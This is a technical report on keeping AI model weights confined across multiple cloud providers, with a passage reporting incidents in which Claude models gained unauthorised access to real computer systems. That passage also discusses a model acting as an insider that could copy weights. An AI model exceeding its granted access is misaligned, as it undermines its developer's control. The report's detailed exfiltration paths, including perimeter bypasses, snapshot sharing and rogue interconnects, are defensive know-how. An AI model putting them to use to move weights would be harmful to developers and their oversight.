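# Keeping model weights confined when training and serving span several cloud providers

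## Why model weights move between clouds

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model learned in training. The software that runs the model is fairly ordinary, and anyone can download open versions of it, but the weights are expensive. Whoever has a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring.

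Training continually changes the weights, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. Training a model and serving it (running it to answer users) both take enormous numbers of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. NVIDIA sells its accelerators, known as GPUs, to nearly every company that runs large data centres. Google designs accelerators called TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium chips, and each company rents its chips out mainly through its own cloud. A developer that wants both TPUs and Trainium chips therefore usually becomes a customer of both companies, with a copy of its model in each cloud.

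The size of a checkpoint follows from two figures, the number of parameters and the number of bytes that store each one. For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

One trillion parameters is an illustrative figure, since developers mostly keep the sizes of their largest models secret. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the total size, often with little loss of quality. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger because it also includes statistics used to compute the next weight update. Adam, a common training method, keeps two such numbers per parameter, which add 8 terabytes at four bytes each. Machines that only serve the model don't need these statistics.

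Two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive and cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in just under 27 minutes. They are still too large for the memory of any one accelerator, so engineers split a model this size across many chips. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) describes an Amazon system that joins 64 Trainium2 chips into one pool of about 6 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of such a model and its working data. Each pool that serves the model needs its own copy. A million Trainium2 chips make up about 15,600 pools, and if one in ten served this model, Amazon alone would hold about 1,560 copies in chip memory.

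### Who trains and serves where in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed more about its suppliers than OpenAI has. In October 2025 it announced an expansion to as many as one million TPUs and named Amazon as its primary training partner and cloud provider. On 6 April 2026 it stated that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Customers could buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, the services through which the three largest cloud companies sell access to AI models. Two weeks after the April statement, Anthropic announced that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips for training and serving together.

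The list has since grown well beyond those three companies. In May 2026, in Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company took over the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and listed a $50 billion building programme with the data-centre company Fluidstack. Converge Digest adds an April contract with CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA GPUs. In July came a purchase of AMD chips, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw; Colossus 1 draws about 0.3 gigawatts.)

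Some of these arrangements are long-term, while others may end early. Anthropic's amended share-offering documents list minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The contracts run to 2033 for Microsoft and Google and to 2036 for Amazon (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). From early 2027, however, either side can leave the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice. Among the smaller suppliers, the commentator Nick Patience noted in November that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which had missed a lease deadline. When such an agreement ends, the developer must remove its weights from that provider's systems and confirm that they are gone.

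OpenAI was closely tied to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for years. According to OpenAI's summary of the two companies' amended agreement, Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and new products normally ship first on Azure, but OpenAI may now serve all its products on any cloud. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, dates the announcement to 27 April 2026 and notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that on 21 October OpenAI's models were on their way to Google Cloud. In April, Anthropic had advertised Claude as the only frontier model available on all three major US clouds, which remained true for about six months.

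Figures for the capacity OpenAI rents are second-hand because the company has made no public filing like Anthropic's. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's contracts at about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Azure. The Vietnamese site index.vn reports a $38 billion deal with Amazon that OpenAI extended by $100 billion over eight years. This matches AIStockWire's count of $248 billion for Amazon across the two developers, which is OpenAI's $138 billion plus Anthropic's $110 billion. The newest supplier is TensorWave, which will provide 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Contracts like these show where OpenAI has chips, but not which sites train a given model and which only serve it.

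### Reasons for the spread

Chip shortages are a major reason model weights move between clouds. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". The shortage already affects users. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. A developer short of chips takes accelerators from whichever provider can supply them soon, and SpaceX could hand over Colossus 1 within the month.

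Price is another reason, though the most prominent claims about it come from sellers. The heads of Google Cloud and Amazon both credited their own chips' low cost when they announced deals with Anthropic. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*, a trade article from late 2025, argues more convincingly that a customer already running at scale on two clouds can compare what the same work costs on each and use the comparison to bargain. The minimum-spending contracts weaken that leverage once Anthropic has signed them. They also make it hard to return to fewer clouds, since Anthropic now owes money to three of them into the 2030s whether or not it uses them, and so has a strong reason to keep its models running on all three.

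Customer demand also spreads weights across clouds. Large companies often have budgets already committed to one cloud and prefer to buy there. Colleen Kapase, an OpenAI vice president, said this is what attracts customers to the cloud companies' online marketplaces when she spoke to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*. Anthropic said in its May announcement that banks, hospitals and governments increasingly need the model to run in their own region, and its Amazon agreement includes more serving capacity in Asia and Europe. Serving these customers therefore puts copies of the weights in more regions as well as with more providers.

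Anthropic also cites resilience. If one provider has an outage, or a power grid cuts supply to a data centre, the developer can move work elsewhere. This only helps if the weights are already at the second provider, or can get there in time, in a form its chips can use. Protection against outages therefore requires extra standing copies, each of which must be guarded.

### Three kinds of movement

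The simplest case is a release, when the developer copies one checkpoint of a finished, tested model to each cloud where it will serve users. This happens perhaps a few times a year for each model, on a date the developer chooses, and involves a few terabytes per destination. The developer has its own account at both ends. Its software in the destination cloud then loads the weights onto as many machines as are needed to meet demand. Where the chips differ, engineers also have to rearrange the weights, because a TPU system and a Trainium system divide a model among their chips differently.

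Updates during training are much more frequent. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that now takes a large share of developers' computing, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The attempts can run on different machines from the adjustments, and in principle in a different cloud. Each round of attempts needs the updated weights, so weights may cross between clouds every few minutes for weeks. The amount of data sent depends heavily on compression. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI does this between providers is not public. Anthropic says it trains on three kinds of chip, but it could do so while keeping each training run inside one cloud.

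In a handover, the developer gives the weights to a service that the cloud provider operates, such as Bedrock. The provider then runs the machines that hold the weights and takes requests from its own customers, so custody changes as well as location. A model's listing in a provider's catalogue does not prove that a handover has happened, because the provider can take the order and the payment while the developer answers the requests from machines elsewhere. Licences are separate from handovers. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, regardless of what OpenAI sells on other clouds.

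Anthropic and OpenAI have published almost nothing about how they carry out any of these movements. In its 2025 and 2026 announcements, Anthropic gives gigawatts, chip counts and dollar sums, but does not explain how a checkpoint gets from Amazon to Google. The closest description is a passage in the October 2026 prospectus, which Forlini quotes, about a "proprietary orchestration layer" that took years to build and places work on Trainium, TPU, NVIDIA and AMD chips across the different clouds. Such a system needs the weights to be at each provider already or to arrive there quickly, and Anthropic did not say which. Its engineers have spoken publicly about running Claude on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines, but that does not show how the weights are copied.

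Even the direction in which weights move between clouds is uncertain. Converge Digest reports that Anthropic uses Trainium for large training runs, TPUs for a mix of serving and training, and NVIDIA chips for bursts of demand. But it gives no source, and Anthropic says Trainium2 chips serve Claude as well as train it. The cloud companies document their networking and copying services in detail, but this documentation only shows what a developer could do with them, not what Anthropic or OpenAI does.

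### What can go wrong

All these copies are at risk of exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the place where its owner means to keep it. Once weights are stolen, the developer cannot take them back or limit the damage by replacing them, as it could with a password.

An outsider may get in with stolen credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens used to verify identity to a cloud. Copying between clouds raises this risk because some credential has to work across the boundary, and a thief who obtains it needs nothing else to get in. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access for money, under pressure or out of conviction. Defences against outsiders do little to stop insiders, because their requests come from an authorised person on an approved network.

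The provider itself may be compromised. Attackers might break into its management systems, a staff member might abuse them, or a government might compel it to hand over data. Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. That warning concerns commercial information, not weights, but the same companies own the machines that hold the weights. Using more providers increases the exposure. If, for illustration, each provider has an independent 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes the weights, the yearly risk is 1% with one provider and about 4.9% with five (1 − 0.99⁵).

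The last threat is a model that acts against its developer. Developers now use their own models as agents that write code and operate internal systems, sometimes with their own credentials, and a model with access to the machinery that copies weights would be a new kind of insider. Anthropic has acknowledged the broader danger, telling investors in its filing that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026). On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic did not mention weights in its short notice, though unauthorised access would be the step before taking them.

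Within a single cloud, the usual defence is a data perimeter, a set of rules under which the provider lets only trusted identities access trusted resources from trusted networks. Suppose a developer keeps its checkpoints at Amazon in a storage bucket, a named container for files. Only the developer's own accounts may read the bucket, and only from its virtual private cloud (VPC), the private network it has inside Amazon's. Its staff and machines may write only to buckets that the developer owns. The network rule stops a thief from using an engineer's stolen password on a laptop at home to read the checkpoints. The resource rule stops an engineer at work from copying a checkpoint to a personal bucket.

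The developer now wants to copy that checkpoint to Google Cloud. If a machine at Google fetches the file, the request comes from outside the VPC, possibly under an identity that Google issued. If a machine at Amazon sends it, the destination is a bucket that Amazon has no record of the developer owning. Either way, the perimeter blocks the copy until the developer writes an exception, which a thief can also try to use. Once the copy is in Google Cloud, Amazon's rules no longer apply to it, and the developer has to protect it with a second perimeter built from Google's rules.

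## What an AWS or Google Cloud perimeter can check at its border

Cloud providers enforce a perimeter by checking each request to a cloud service, such as a request to read a file. A request comes with facts, called attributes, about the caller, the network it came through and the file it concerns. The provider compares these attributes with the customer's rules. A perimeter can therefore check only what the provider knows about a request, and only requests that reach that provider.

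### How AWS tests a request

A large Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer usually holds many accounts and groups them into an organisation, and AWS gives that organisation a unique ID. Much of an AWS perimeter consists of checks on that ID.

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines the identities, resources and networks that a perimeter trusts. Trusted identities are the customer's own users and roles, plus AWS services acting for the customer. A role is an identity with set permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. Trusted resources are those that the customer's accounts own, or that AWS services own and use on the customer's behalf. Expected networks are the customer's data centres and VPCs, and the networks of those AWS services. A request has to pass all three tests, and the caller also needs ordinary permission for the particular file.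 AWS therefore calls the three conditions necessary but not sufficient in a white paper on perimeters.

Customers write the tests into three kinds of policy. A service control policy limits what the customer's own identities may do. A resource control policy limits access to the customer's resources, whoever makes the request. An endpoint policy limits what may pass through a VPC endpoint, which is a private connection from a VPC to an AWS service such as S3, Amazon's file storage. Each test belongs in two of these policies. For example, the developer puts the network test in the service control policy to stop its own roles from working on an unexpected network, and in the resource control policy to stop anyone on such a network from reaching its buckets.

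The tests read a small number of attributes. AWS documents when each one is present:

| Attribute | What it holds | When it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| `aws:PrincipalOrgID` | ID of the caller's AWS organisation | The caller is anonymous or belongs to no organisation |
| `aws:ResourceOrgID` | ID of the AWS organisation that owns the target | The owner's account belongs to no organisation |
| `aws:SourceVpc`, `aws:SourceVpce` | The VPC and the endpoint that the request came through | The request did not use a VPC endpoint |
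| `aws:VpceOrgID` | ID of the organisation that owns the endpoint | There was no endpoint, or its owner belongs to no organisation |
| `aws:SourceIp` | The caller's public internet address | The request used a VPC endpoint |

A request carries either a public address or the VPC attributes, never both, so every network rule has to allow for empty fields. AWS offers "if exists" versions of its comparisons, which count an empty attribute as a match. This makes a rule that refuses requests stricter. For example, a rule that refuses any request whose endpoint belongs to another organisation will also refuse requests that used no endpoint. In a rule that permits requests, however, "if exists" can let data out. Mooney's *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations* describes an engineer copying company data to a personal bucket whose account belongs to no organisation. The bucket owner's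 organisation ID is empty, so a rule that permits writes to the company's own organisation "if exists" allows the copy.

The white paper warns of a similar mistake in endpoint policies. An administrator might only require the bucket and the caller to belong to the same organisation. An intruder on one of the developer's machines could then bring credentials from a private AWS account and write to a bucket in that account. The rule would allow this because the bucket and the caller both belong to the intruder's organisation. The policy therefore has to name the developer's organisation.

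Some ways of moving data pass the resource test even when an administrator has written it correctly. A developer's machine may hold weights on a virtual disk, and AWS lets customers save a snapshot of the disk and share it with another account. The sharing request passes the test because the developer owns the snapshot. Mooney ran this attack with Stratus Red Team, an open-source tool that simulates intrusions, using a role that stood in for a compromised one. The request also bypassed the endpoint policy because it went to AWS's public address. A separate rule can forbid the sharing action itself, with an exception for a privileged identity if the developer needs one.

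Service control policies also don't apply to AWS's own service identities or to the management account, from which the customer sets organisation-wide policy. An intruder who takes over the management account can work around most of the perimeter.

Few AWS customers use the organisation-wide policies that AWS recommends for data perimeters. Mooney cites Datadog's 2025 cloud security report, which found that about 40% of organisations used data perimeters, mostly by attaching rules to individual resources. Fewer than 1% of that group used the organisation-wide policies. A rule attached to one bucket is weaker because anyone allowed to edit the bucket's policy can replace it entirely. The figures cover companies of every sort, so they don't show how AI labs configure AWS, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its AWS policies.

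### Google's service perimeters

Google's version is VPC Service Controls. An administrator draws a service perimeter around one or more projects, which are Google Cloud's containers for a customer's resources. Google Cloud says that services inside the perimeter can communicate freely, but that by default it blocks requests to its services that cross the perimeter. For example, a copy between two storage buckets works if both are inside and fails if one is outside.

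Administrators make exceptions with ingress and egress rules. An ingress rule lets a caller outside the perimeter reach something inside it, and an egress rule lets a caller inside reach Google resources outside. Each has a "from" part, listing identities and network origins, and a "to" part, listing services, operations and projects. A rule can be narrow enough to let one program on one network perform one operation on one project's files.

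Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* explains that "ingress" and "egress" describe the direction of the request, whichever way the data moves. Someone outside the perimeter who downloads a checkpoint from a bucket inside it needs an ingress rule, although the weights are going out. An administrator who takes "ingress" to mean incoming data could approve a rule that lets weights leave. Some of the broad settings also admit more than they appear to. One admits any service account (the kind of identity Google gives to a program), including those that belong to other organisations. With that setting, only the bucket's ordinary permissions keep outsiders out of the bucket.

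When one request involves two Google perimeters, both have to allow it, even if different teams wrote their rules. Suppose a program and a bucket are in perimeter A and a second bucket is in perimeter B. For the program to copy files between the buckets in both directions, each perimeter needs an egress rule naming the other's bucket, and B also needs an ingress rule for the program.

These checks cover only services that Google manages. Google's overview says that the perimeter does not block access to third-party services on the internet. InfoQ's *Preventing Data Exfiltration*, written by an engineer who set up these perimeters at a financial technology company, reports that they control calls to Google's storage and other services but not outgoing internet traffic from virtual machines, for which the company needed firewalls.

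### One checkpoint, two requests

Suppose a developer keeps a checkpoint in an S3 bucket inside its AWS perimeter. A program on a Google Cloud machine inside the developer's Google perimeter reads the file over the internet and writes it to a Google bucket in the same perimeter. This single copy operation consists of two separate requests, a read sent to Amazon and a write sent to Google.

Before the read, the program needs an identity that AWS accepts. Today it usually gets one by exchanging a signed token from Google for short-lived credentials to a role in the developer's AWS account. AWS can restrict who makes this exchange. Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies* gives a sample organisation-wide rule that refuses outside sign-ins unless they come from the company's own area of GitHub, the code-hosting service. According to Classmethod, AWS role policies and resource control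 policies have since January 2026 also been able to test details specific to Google's tokens, so an administrator can restrict which Google callers may take the role. If the caller arrives through a VPC endpoint, the role can also require a particular network, as AWS's *Use VPC condition keys to control federated access* describes. This program connects over the internet, so its request carries no VPC information to check.

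With the role's credentials in hand, the program makes its two requests, and the two providers see the following:

| | Amazon, on the read | Google, on the write |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A role in the developer's organisation, with Google recorded as the outside identity provider (`aws:FederatedProvider`) | The developer's service account |
| Network | The public address of the Google machine or its gateway; all VPC attributes empty | The developer's own Google project and VPC network |
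| Storage | A bucket in the developer's AWS organisation | A bucket in a project inside the perimeter |
| Other end of the copy | No attribute | No attribute |
| Result without an exception | Refused on the network test | Allowed |

Amazon's refusal may seem odd, since the role and the bucket both belong to the developer. The reason is the network. A sample policy in AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* refuses an S3 request when all of these are true:

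- it does not come from one of the company's listed public addresses
- it did not come through a VPC endpoint that the company's organisation owns
- the role making it does not carry a special exception tag
- no AWS service is making the request, either for itself or on the caller's behalf

The read from Google meets every condition for denial, so the AWS administrator has to change one to allow it. Adding the Google machine's address to the list is simple, but the perimeter then accepts that address for every identity in the organisation and from every machine behind the same gateway. If the developer later gives up the address, Google may assign it to another customer while the AWS list still includes it. Tagging the role limits the exception to one identity but removes the network test for that role. A thief who copies the role's credentials can then use them from anywhere until they expire.

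An administrator can combine the two exceptions by tagging the role and adding a second rule that denies its requests from any address except the Google machine's. A thief would then need both the credentials and a way to send requests from that address. If the service control policy restricts the networks from which the developer's roles can work, it needs the same exception. None of this is necessary if the request reaches S3 through an endpoint in the developer's own VPC, but that requires a private connection between the clouds.

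The Google administrator has much less to do. VPC Service Controls does not evaluate the read, because it is a request to Amazon. If a firewall blocks outgoing traffic, someone has to open a path to S3 in the firewall, but the perimeter does not change. The write stays inside the perimeter and needs no rule unless the program runs in a Google project outside it. In that case, an ingress rule should name the program's service account, the project it runs in, the operation that creates files and the project that holds the destination bucket.

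This is convenient for the developer but leaves a serious gap. An intruder who takes control of the program after the checkpoint arrives at Google can read the file from the Google bucket, which is an ordinary request inside the perimeter, and send it to an S3 bucket in a private AWS account. Google's perimeter does not check the upload because S3 is not a Google service. If the intruder used the developer's role for the upload, a service control policy would block it because the bucket belongs to a different organisation. If the intruder used their own AWS credentials, none of the rules of the developer's AWS organisation would apply, because the caller, the bucket and the network would all be outside it.

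The remaining defence is the firewall on the Google side, which must already allow connections to S3 for the legitimate copy. Filtering by IP address cannot separate the developer's bucket from the intruder's, because S3 customers share addresses. The bucket's name usually appears in the hostname the program connects to, so a firewall that filters by hostname can allow only the developer's bucket. It must also block S3's general hostnames, because requests to those have the bucket's name in the encrypted part, where the firewall cannot read it.

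When a machine at Amazon sends the file to Google instead, AWS policies don't apply to the upload because it is a request to Google. On the AWS side, the upload is blocked only if the VPC has no open route out. If the program signs in to Google with a token from AWS, customers can restrict which identities may obtain such tokens and which outside service the tokens are for, according to AWS's *Controlling access with IAM policies*. The Google administrator now has to write an ingress rule, which can name an identity from outside Google and, through a condition called an access level, the address of the sending machine.

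Testing can also easily miss the exceptions that rare jobs need. Google's dry-run mode logs the requests a perimeter would have refused but lets them through. The InfoQ author enforced a perimeter after such a test, and three weeks later the company's dashboards stopped updating because the test had missed a monthly batch job. A test is even more likely to miss a release copy that runs a few times a year. The copy would then fail on release day, when engineers are under pressure to get the model out and are most likely to add a hasty, broad exception.

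### Whether any perimeter spans both clouds

Security engineers often say that no perimeter spans two providers. The documentation mostly supports this, though AWS and Google Cloud can each recognise some things that belong to the other.

AWS rules can name a Google caller, as the sign-in rules do, but they cannot name a Google project as a trusted resource. The attributes that describe a resource's owner hold only AWS account numbers, organisation IDs and positions within an AWS organisation. An AWS administrator therefore cannot write "this role may send checkpoints to our Google bucket and nowhere else" as a perimeter rule.

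Google's rules go slightly further. Ingress and egress rules accept third-party identities, and egress rules have a field for external resources that accepts the name of an S3 bucket or a Microsoft Azure storage container. This field is the closest thing to a cross-cloud perimeter rule in either company's documentation, but it works only for BigQuery Omni, a Google service that queries data held in other clouds. It has no effect on a program that copies files between S3 and a Google bucket.

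Amazon's rules stop applying once the copy reaches Google, so cancelling the AWS role when the job finishes only prevents further reads from S3. If the Google copy needs deleting or tighter rules, someone has to do that in Google Cloud. When weights are copied between two Google perimeters, both apply their rules to the same request and either can refuse it, whereas no single request is checked by both Amazon and Google.

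AWS and Google also keep separate records. AWS CloudTrail logs reads of individual S3 files only if the customer has turned that on. An entry for the read can show the role, the outside identity provider and the public IP address. Google's Cloud Audit Logs can record the write but contain no perimeter decision about the read, because Google made none. The developer can export both logs to one system and match them by time and size. A checkpoint read at Amazon with no matching write at Google would be a strong warning sign, but two terabytes may be gone before anyone compares the logs.

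Separate administration causes failures that are harder to notice. AWS customers set organisation-wide rules from their management account, while Google customers set theirs in an access policy, usually for the whole Google organisation. Changing one does not change the other. If the Google team shuts down the project that ran the copy, the AWS exception remains until someone removes it in AWS. Giving one team control of both clouds would help keep the rules consistent, but a thief who took over one of that team's accounts might then be able to open both borders.

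### Products sold as working across clouds

Several companies, including Google, sell controls that cover more than one cloud. Google says on its *VPC Service Controls* product page that customers can govern AI agents inside perimeters "even across clouds". The claim is based on support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call tools and data sources on other systems.

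Google Cloud says in its announcement that administrators can use the identity of an agent or a group of agents in ingress and egress rules, and can cut off a compromised agent at the perimeter. Google's documentation still marks agent identities in these rules as a preview feature. Administrators can also restrict tool calls, for example by allowing an agent to make only calls that read data. Such control is most useful for agents that work close to the weights.

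Google Cloud's *Control MCP use in a VPC Service Controls perimeter* states that the product cannot control access to MCP servers outside Google Cloud. An agent running at Amazon must satisfy Google's rules to call a tool inside the perimeter, but the perimeter does not restrict an agent inside it from calling a tool server at Amazon. The product page's phrase "across clouds" is therefore accurate only for incoming requests. For weights going out, which is the dangerous direction, the perimeter adds no protection beyond the firewall. Ordinary permissions determine whether the agent can read the checkpoint in the first place.

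Other products let a customer administer several clouds from one place. Turbot's *Trusted Access Guardrails* describes policies for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud that list the accounts, services and organisations a customer allows to receive access to its resources. The product can either report grants that break these policies or enforce the lists. The lists apply to each cloud's resources separately, and the account-level lists allow everything until the customer changes them. The product could catch an engineer who shares a checkpoint bucket with an unknown account, but not the intruder who reads a file with a valid identity and uploads it elsewhere, because that involves no grant.

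Monitoring products can require more exceptions to a perimeter. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud scans a customer's resources for security problems in Google Cloud as well as in Azure. Microsoft says customers must write ingress and egress rules for the scanner's service accounts before it can scan inside a Google perimeter. The scanner may find a badly configured bucket before an attacker does, but the developer has to admit another company's identities to the area that holds its weights. The developer should limit those identities to projects and operations that don't expose the checkpoints.

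The network-security company Aviatrix (2026) says that VPC Service Controls, Google's perimeter, stops only theft from one Google service to another. To cover the outgoing path this leaves open, it sells a control for agents on Google's platform that blocks outgoing connections unless the customer has permitted them. Aviatrix has a commercial interest in describing this gap, but Google's documentation describes the same limit. Because the control acts on connections, it can stop an upload to Amazon that neither cloud's perimeter would check. It still has to permit the developer's own copying route, so its value for protecting weights depends on how precisely the customer can specify that route, down to the individual bucket.

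## Private links between clouds: AWS Interconnect and its counterparts

The copy from S3 to Google needed an exception in the developer's AWS perimeter because the Google machine sent its request over the public internet. A private interconnect, a dedicated link between two clouds that avoids the public internet, removes the need for that exception. The request enters the developer's own VPC at Amazon and reaches S3 through an endpoint there, so it arrives from a network the perimeter already allows. But the link also lets machines in the two private networks connect directly, and neither company's perimeter checks that traffic.

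### From ordered cables to links on demand

Google has sold private links to other clouds since 2023 under the name Cross-Cloud Interconnect. InfoQ (2026) lists AWS, Azure, Oracle and Alibaba as the clouds it supported at launch. The customer has to order physical ports. For a link to AWS, Google reserves two ports in a building the customer chooses. The customer then orders matching ports from AWS, downloads a letter confirming the right to use them and sends it to Google, which starts work on the connection. Google Cloud puts the wait at one to four weeks. Capacity comes in steps of 10 or 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). The customer has to set up the backup connection.

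On 30 November 2025 AWS (2025) announced a preview of a managed alternative, AWS Interconnect, with Google as the first partner. Google calls its half Partner Cross-Cloud Interconnect. The two companies cabled a pool of capacity between their networks in advance, so a customer can take a share within minutes. Each link runs over four connections in at least two buildings. Earlier managed links include Google's link to Oracle's cloud, offered since July 2024 according to Futuriom's *AWS and Google Launch Mutual Connectivity Service* (2025), and the one Oracle and Microsoft made by joining their private-line services, FastConnect and ExpressRoute.

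AWS has since added other clouds:

| Cloud linked to AWS | Status | AWS regions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Generally available since April 2026 | Five at launch: N. Virginia, N. California, Oregon, London, Frankfurt |
| Oracle | Preview in May 2026, generally available by 31 August | N. Virginia |
| Microsoft Azure | Preview since 31 August 2026 | N. Virginia, N. California, Sydney, Frankfurt |

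AWS published the specification for these links on GitHub under an open licence, and any cloud provider that meets AWS's requirements for reliability and support can implement it. Microsoft's *Introducing Azure Multicloud Interconnect for AWS* (2026) confirms that the Azure link uses the same specification.

Google also uses it for an extension announced on 12 November in *Simplifying last mile cloud connectivity with Lumen and partner Cross-Cloud Interconnect* (2026). Lumen, a network operator, carries traffic between Google and places with no direct link to it, including customers' own data centres and "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. The preview covers Northern Virginia at 1 to 50 Gbps. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent from neoclouds such as CoreWeave and TensorWave, so the extension could eventually matter for weights. Google doesn't name any connected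 neocloud in the announcement.

Neither developer has disclosed whether it uses these products. Companies with contracts worth tens of billions of dollars could negotiate private capacity that providers don't list publicly.

### Setting up a link

A developer that starts from AWS and connects to Google goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** An administrator at AWS picks Google Cloud, a region on each side and a bandwidth. The administrator also picks a Direct Connect gateway, the AWS object to which private lines attach, and enters the ID of the Google project at the other end.
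2. **Activation key.** AWS sends the request to Google and shows the administrator a key.
3. **Acceptance.** Someone with rights in the Google project enters the key, the AWS account ID and the address ranges that Google should announce to AWS. They then join the project's VPC to a network that Google runs for the link.
4. **Gateway.** The AWS administrator connects the Direct Connect gateway to a gateway on the VPC that will use the link.
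5. **Routes.** The administrator adds a route that sends traffic for Google's addresses through that gateway. The machines' own firewall rules must also accept the traffic.

AWS demonstrated the setup by having a Google machine fetch a web page from an Amazon machine at its private address. Setup can also begin at Google, with AWS accepting. The two networks must use different address ranges and the same maximum packet size, or packets can be lost without an error.

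The key shows that someone with rights at each end agreed to the link, but none of the documented steps checks that the same company owns both ends.

### Who could open one, and how to stop them

An AWS identity needs the permission `interconnect:CreateConnection` to request a link, or `interconnect:AcceptConnectionProposal` to accept one requested elsewhere. Google has an equivalent permission for its side of the link. An intruder who gained the AWS permission to request links in a developer's account could enter the ID of their own Google project, where they have every permission, and accept the link there.

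The intruder would still need a path from the link to the machines or storage that hold weights. Creating one may take little work if the developer already uses private lines, because a new link can attach to an existing Direct Connect gateway (AWS, 2026). Other gateways already connected to that gateway can receive the new routes automatically, and some VPCs are set to accept them.

An administrator can restrict who creates links, but AWS doesn't seem to offer a rule that allows links only to the developer's own Google project. The conditions that AWS lists for these permissions concern tags, which are labels that customers attach to resources, and none of them identifies the account at the other end.

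The practical solution is a service control policy that denies both actions and `interconnect:UpdateConnection` to everyone except one closely guarded network role. In accounts that hold weights but never need a link, the policy can deny all three actions to everyone. Service control policies don't apply to the management account.

AWS re:Post's *AWS Multicloud Interconnect Failures (AWS to GCP)*, a troubleshooting article, describes a customer with full administrator rights who tried for three days to create a link. Eight attempts failed with no error message. The organisation's policies permitted only approved services, and AWS Interconnect was not one of them. The link also needed an exception in Google's VPC Service Controls for the Google service account that builds it. After the customer fixed both problems, the next attempt worked.

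The article warns that a policy that instead forbids a list of named actions can miss the new links, because AWS Interconnect's permissions are separate from those of the older Direct Connect service. Blocking every Direct Connect action does not block AWS Interconnect. Google's perimeter does not protect against the intruder described above either, since a private Google project would be outside it.

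Blocked attempts can be hard to spot. In the re:Post case, AWS's log recorded the acceptance as successful and pending, and the refusal came later without a log entry. This is unusual, since AWS normally refuses a forbidden call at once, so a developer should test its own policy and not rely on the documentation. Alerts should cover every request, whatever the result. An alert on the bill might miss a small link, because since May 2026 AWS has given each customer one free 500-megabit link per region to each generally available partner cloud (AWS, 2026).

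### What MACsec encrypts

AWS Interconnect encrypts traffic between the two companies' routers with MACsec, a standard that protects the physical link between two neighbouring network devices. AWS configures the routers to send customer traffic only while the encryption session is active, and calls this encryption "non-negotiable" for any provider that wants to join.

The older method is less strict. MACsec is optional on the AWS ports that customers order for this method, and according to AWS's *MAC Security in Direct Connect*, new MACsec connections start in "should encrypt" mode. If the two routers fail to set up encryption in this mode, traffic flows unencrypted. Customers can switch to "must encrypt", which stops the traffic instead, but AWS can undo that setting. If a customer schedules the stored key for deletion and ignores AWS's warning email for 30 days, AWS detaches the key. If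 it was the connection's last key, AWS also returns the connection to "should encrypt" to avoid a sudden loss of traffic.

MACsec covers one hop of the journey. Suppose a machine at Amazon sends part of a checkpoint to a machine at Google:

| Stretch of the path | Who encrypts the traffic |
|---|---|
| Amazon's network, from the region to the building where the clouds meet | Amazon, with its own keys |
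| Between Amazon's router and Google's router | Both providers, with MACsec |
| Google's network, from that building to the region | Google, by its own methods |

The routers where the clouds meet decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again for the next stretch, so the weights are readable inside them unless the developer has added its own encryption. MACsec therefore protects against a thief who taps the cable between the two routers, but not against a thief who controls a router, a provider's employee, or a government that can compel the provider to act. AWS itself says MACsec "does not provide end-to-end encryption" across several network segments. Microsoft promises an "end-to-end private path" on its Azure link, but that phrase describes the data's route, not its encryption.

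The developer can close most of this gap. Programs normally connect to S3 over HTTPS, which encrypts data between Amazon's storage service and the program that reads it. The routers in between handle only encrypted data, though the storage service still handles the file itself. The developer can also run an IPsec tunnel over the link to encrypt all traffic between two gateways. *GCP Cross-Cloud Interconnect*, by the data-security company VGS, describes such a design. Its tunnel passes through a gateway that Amazon operates, so it protects the path to Amazon but does not keep the data from Amazon.

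### Storage over the link

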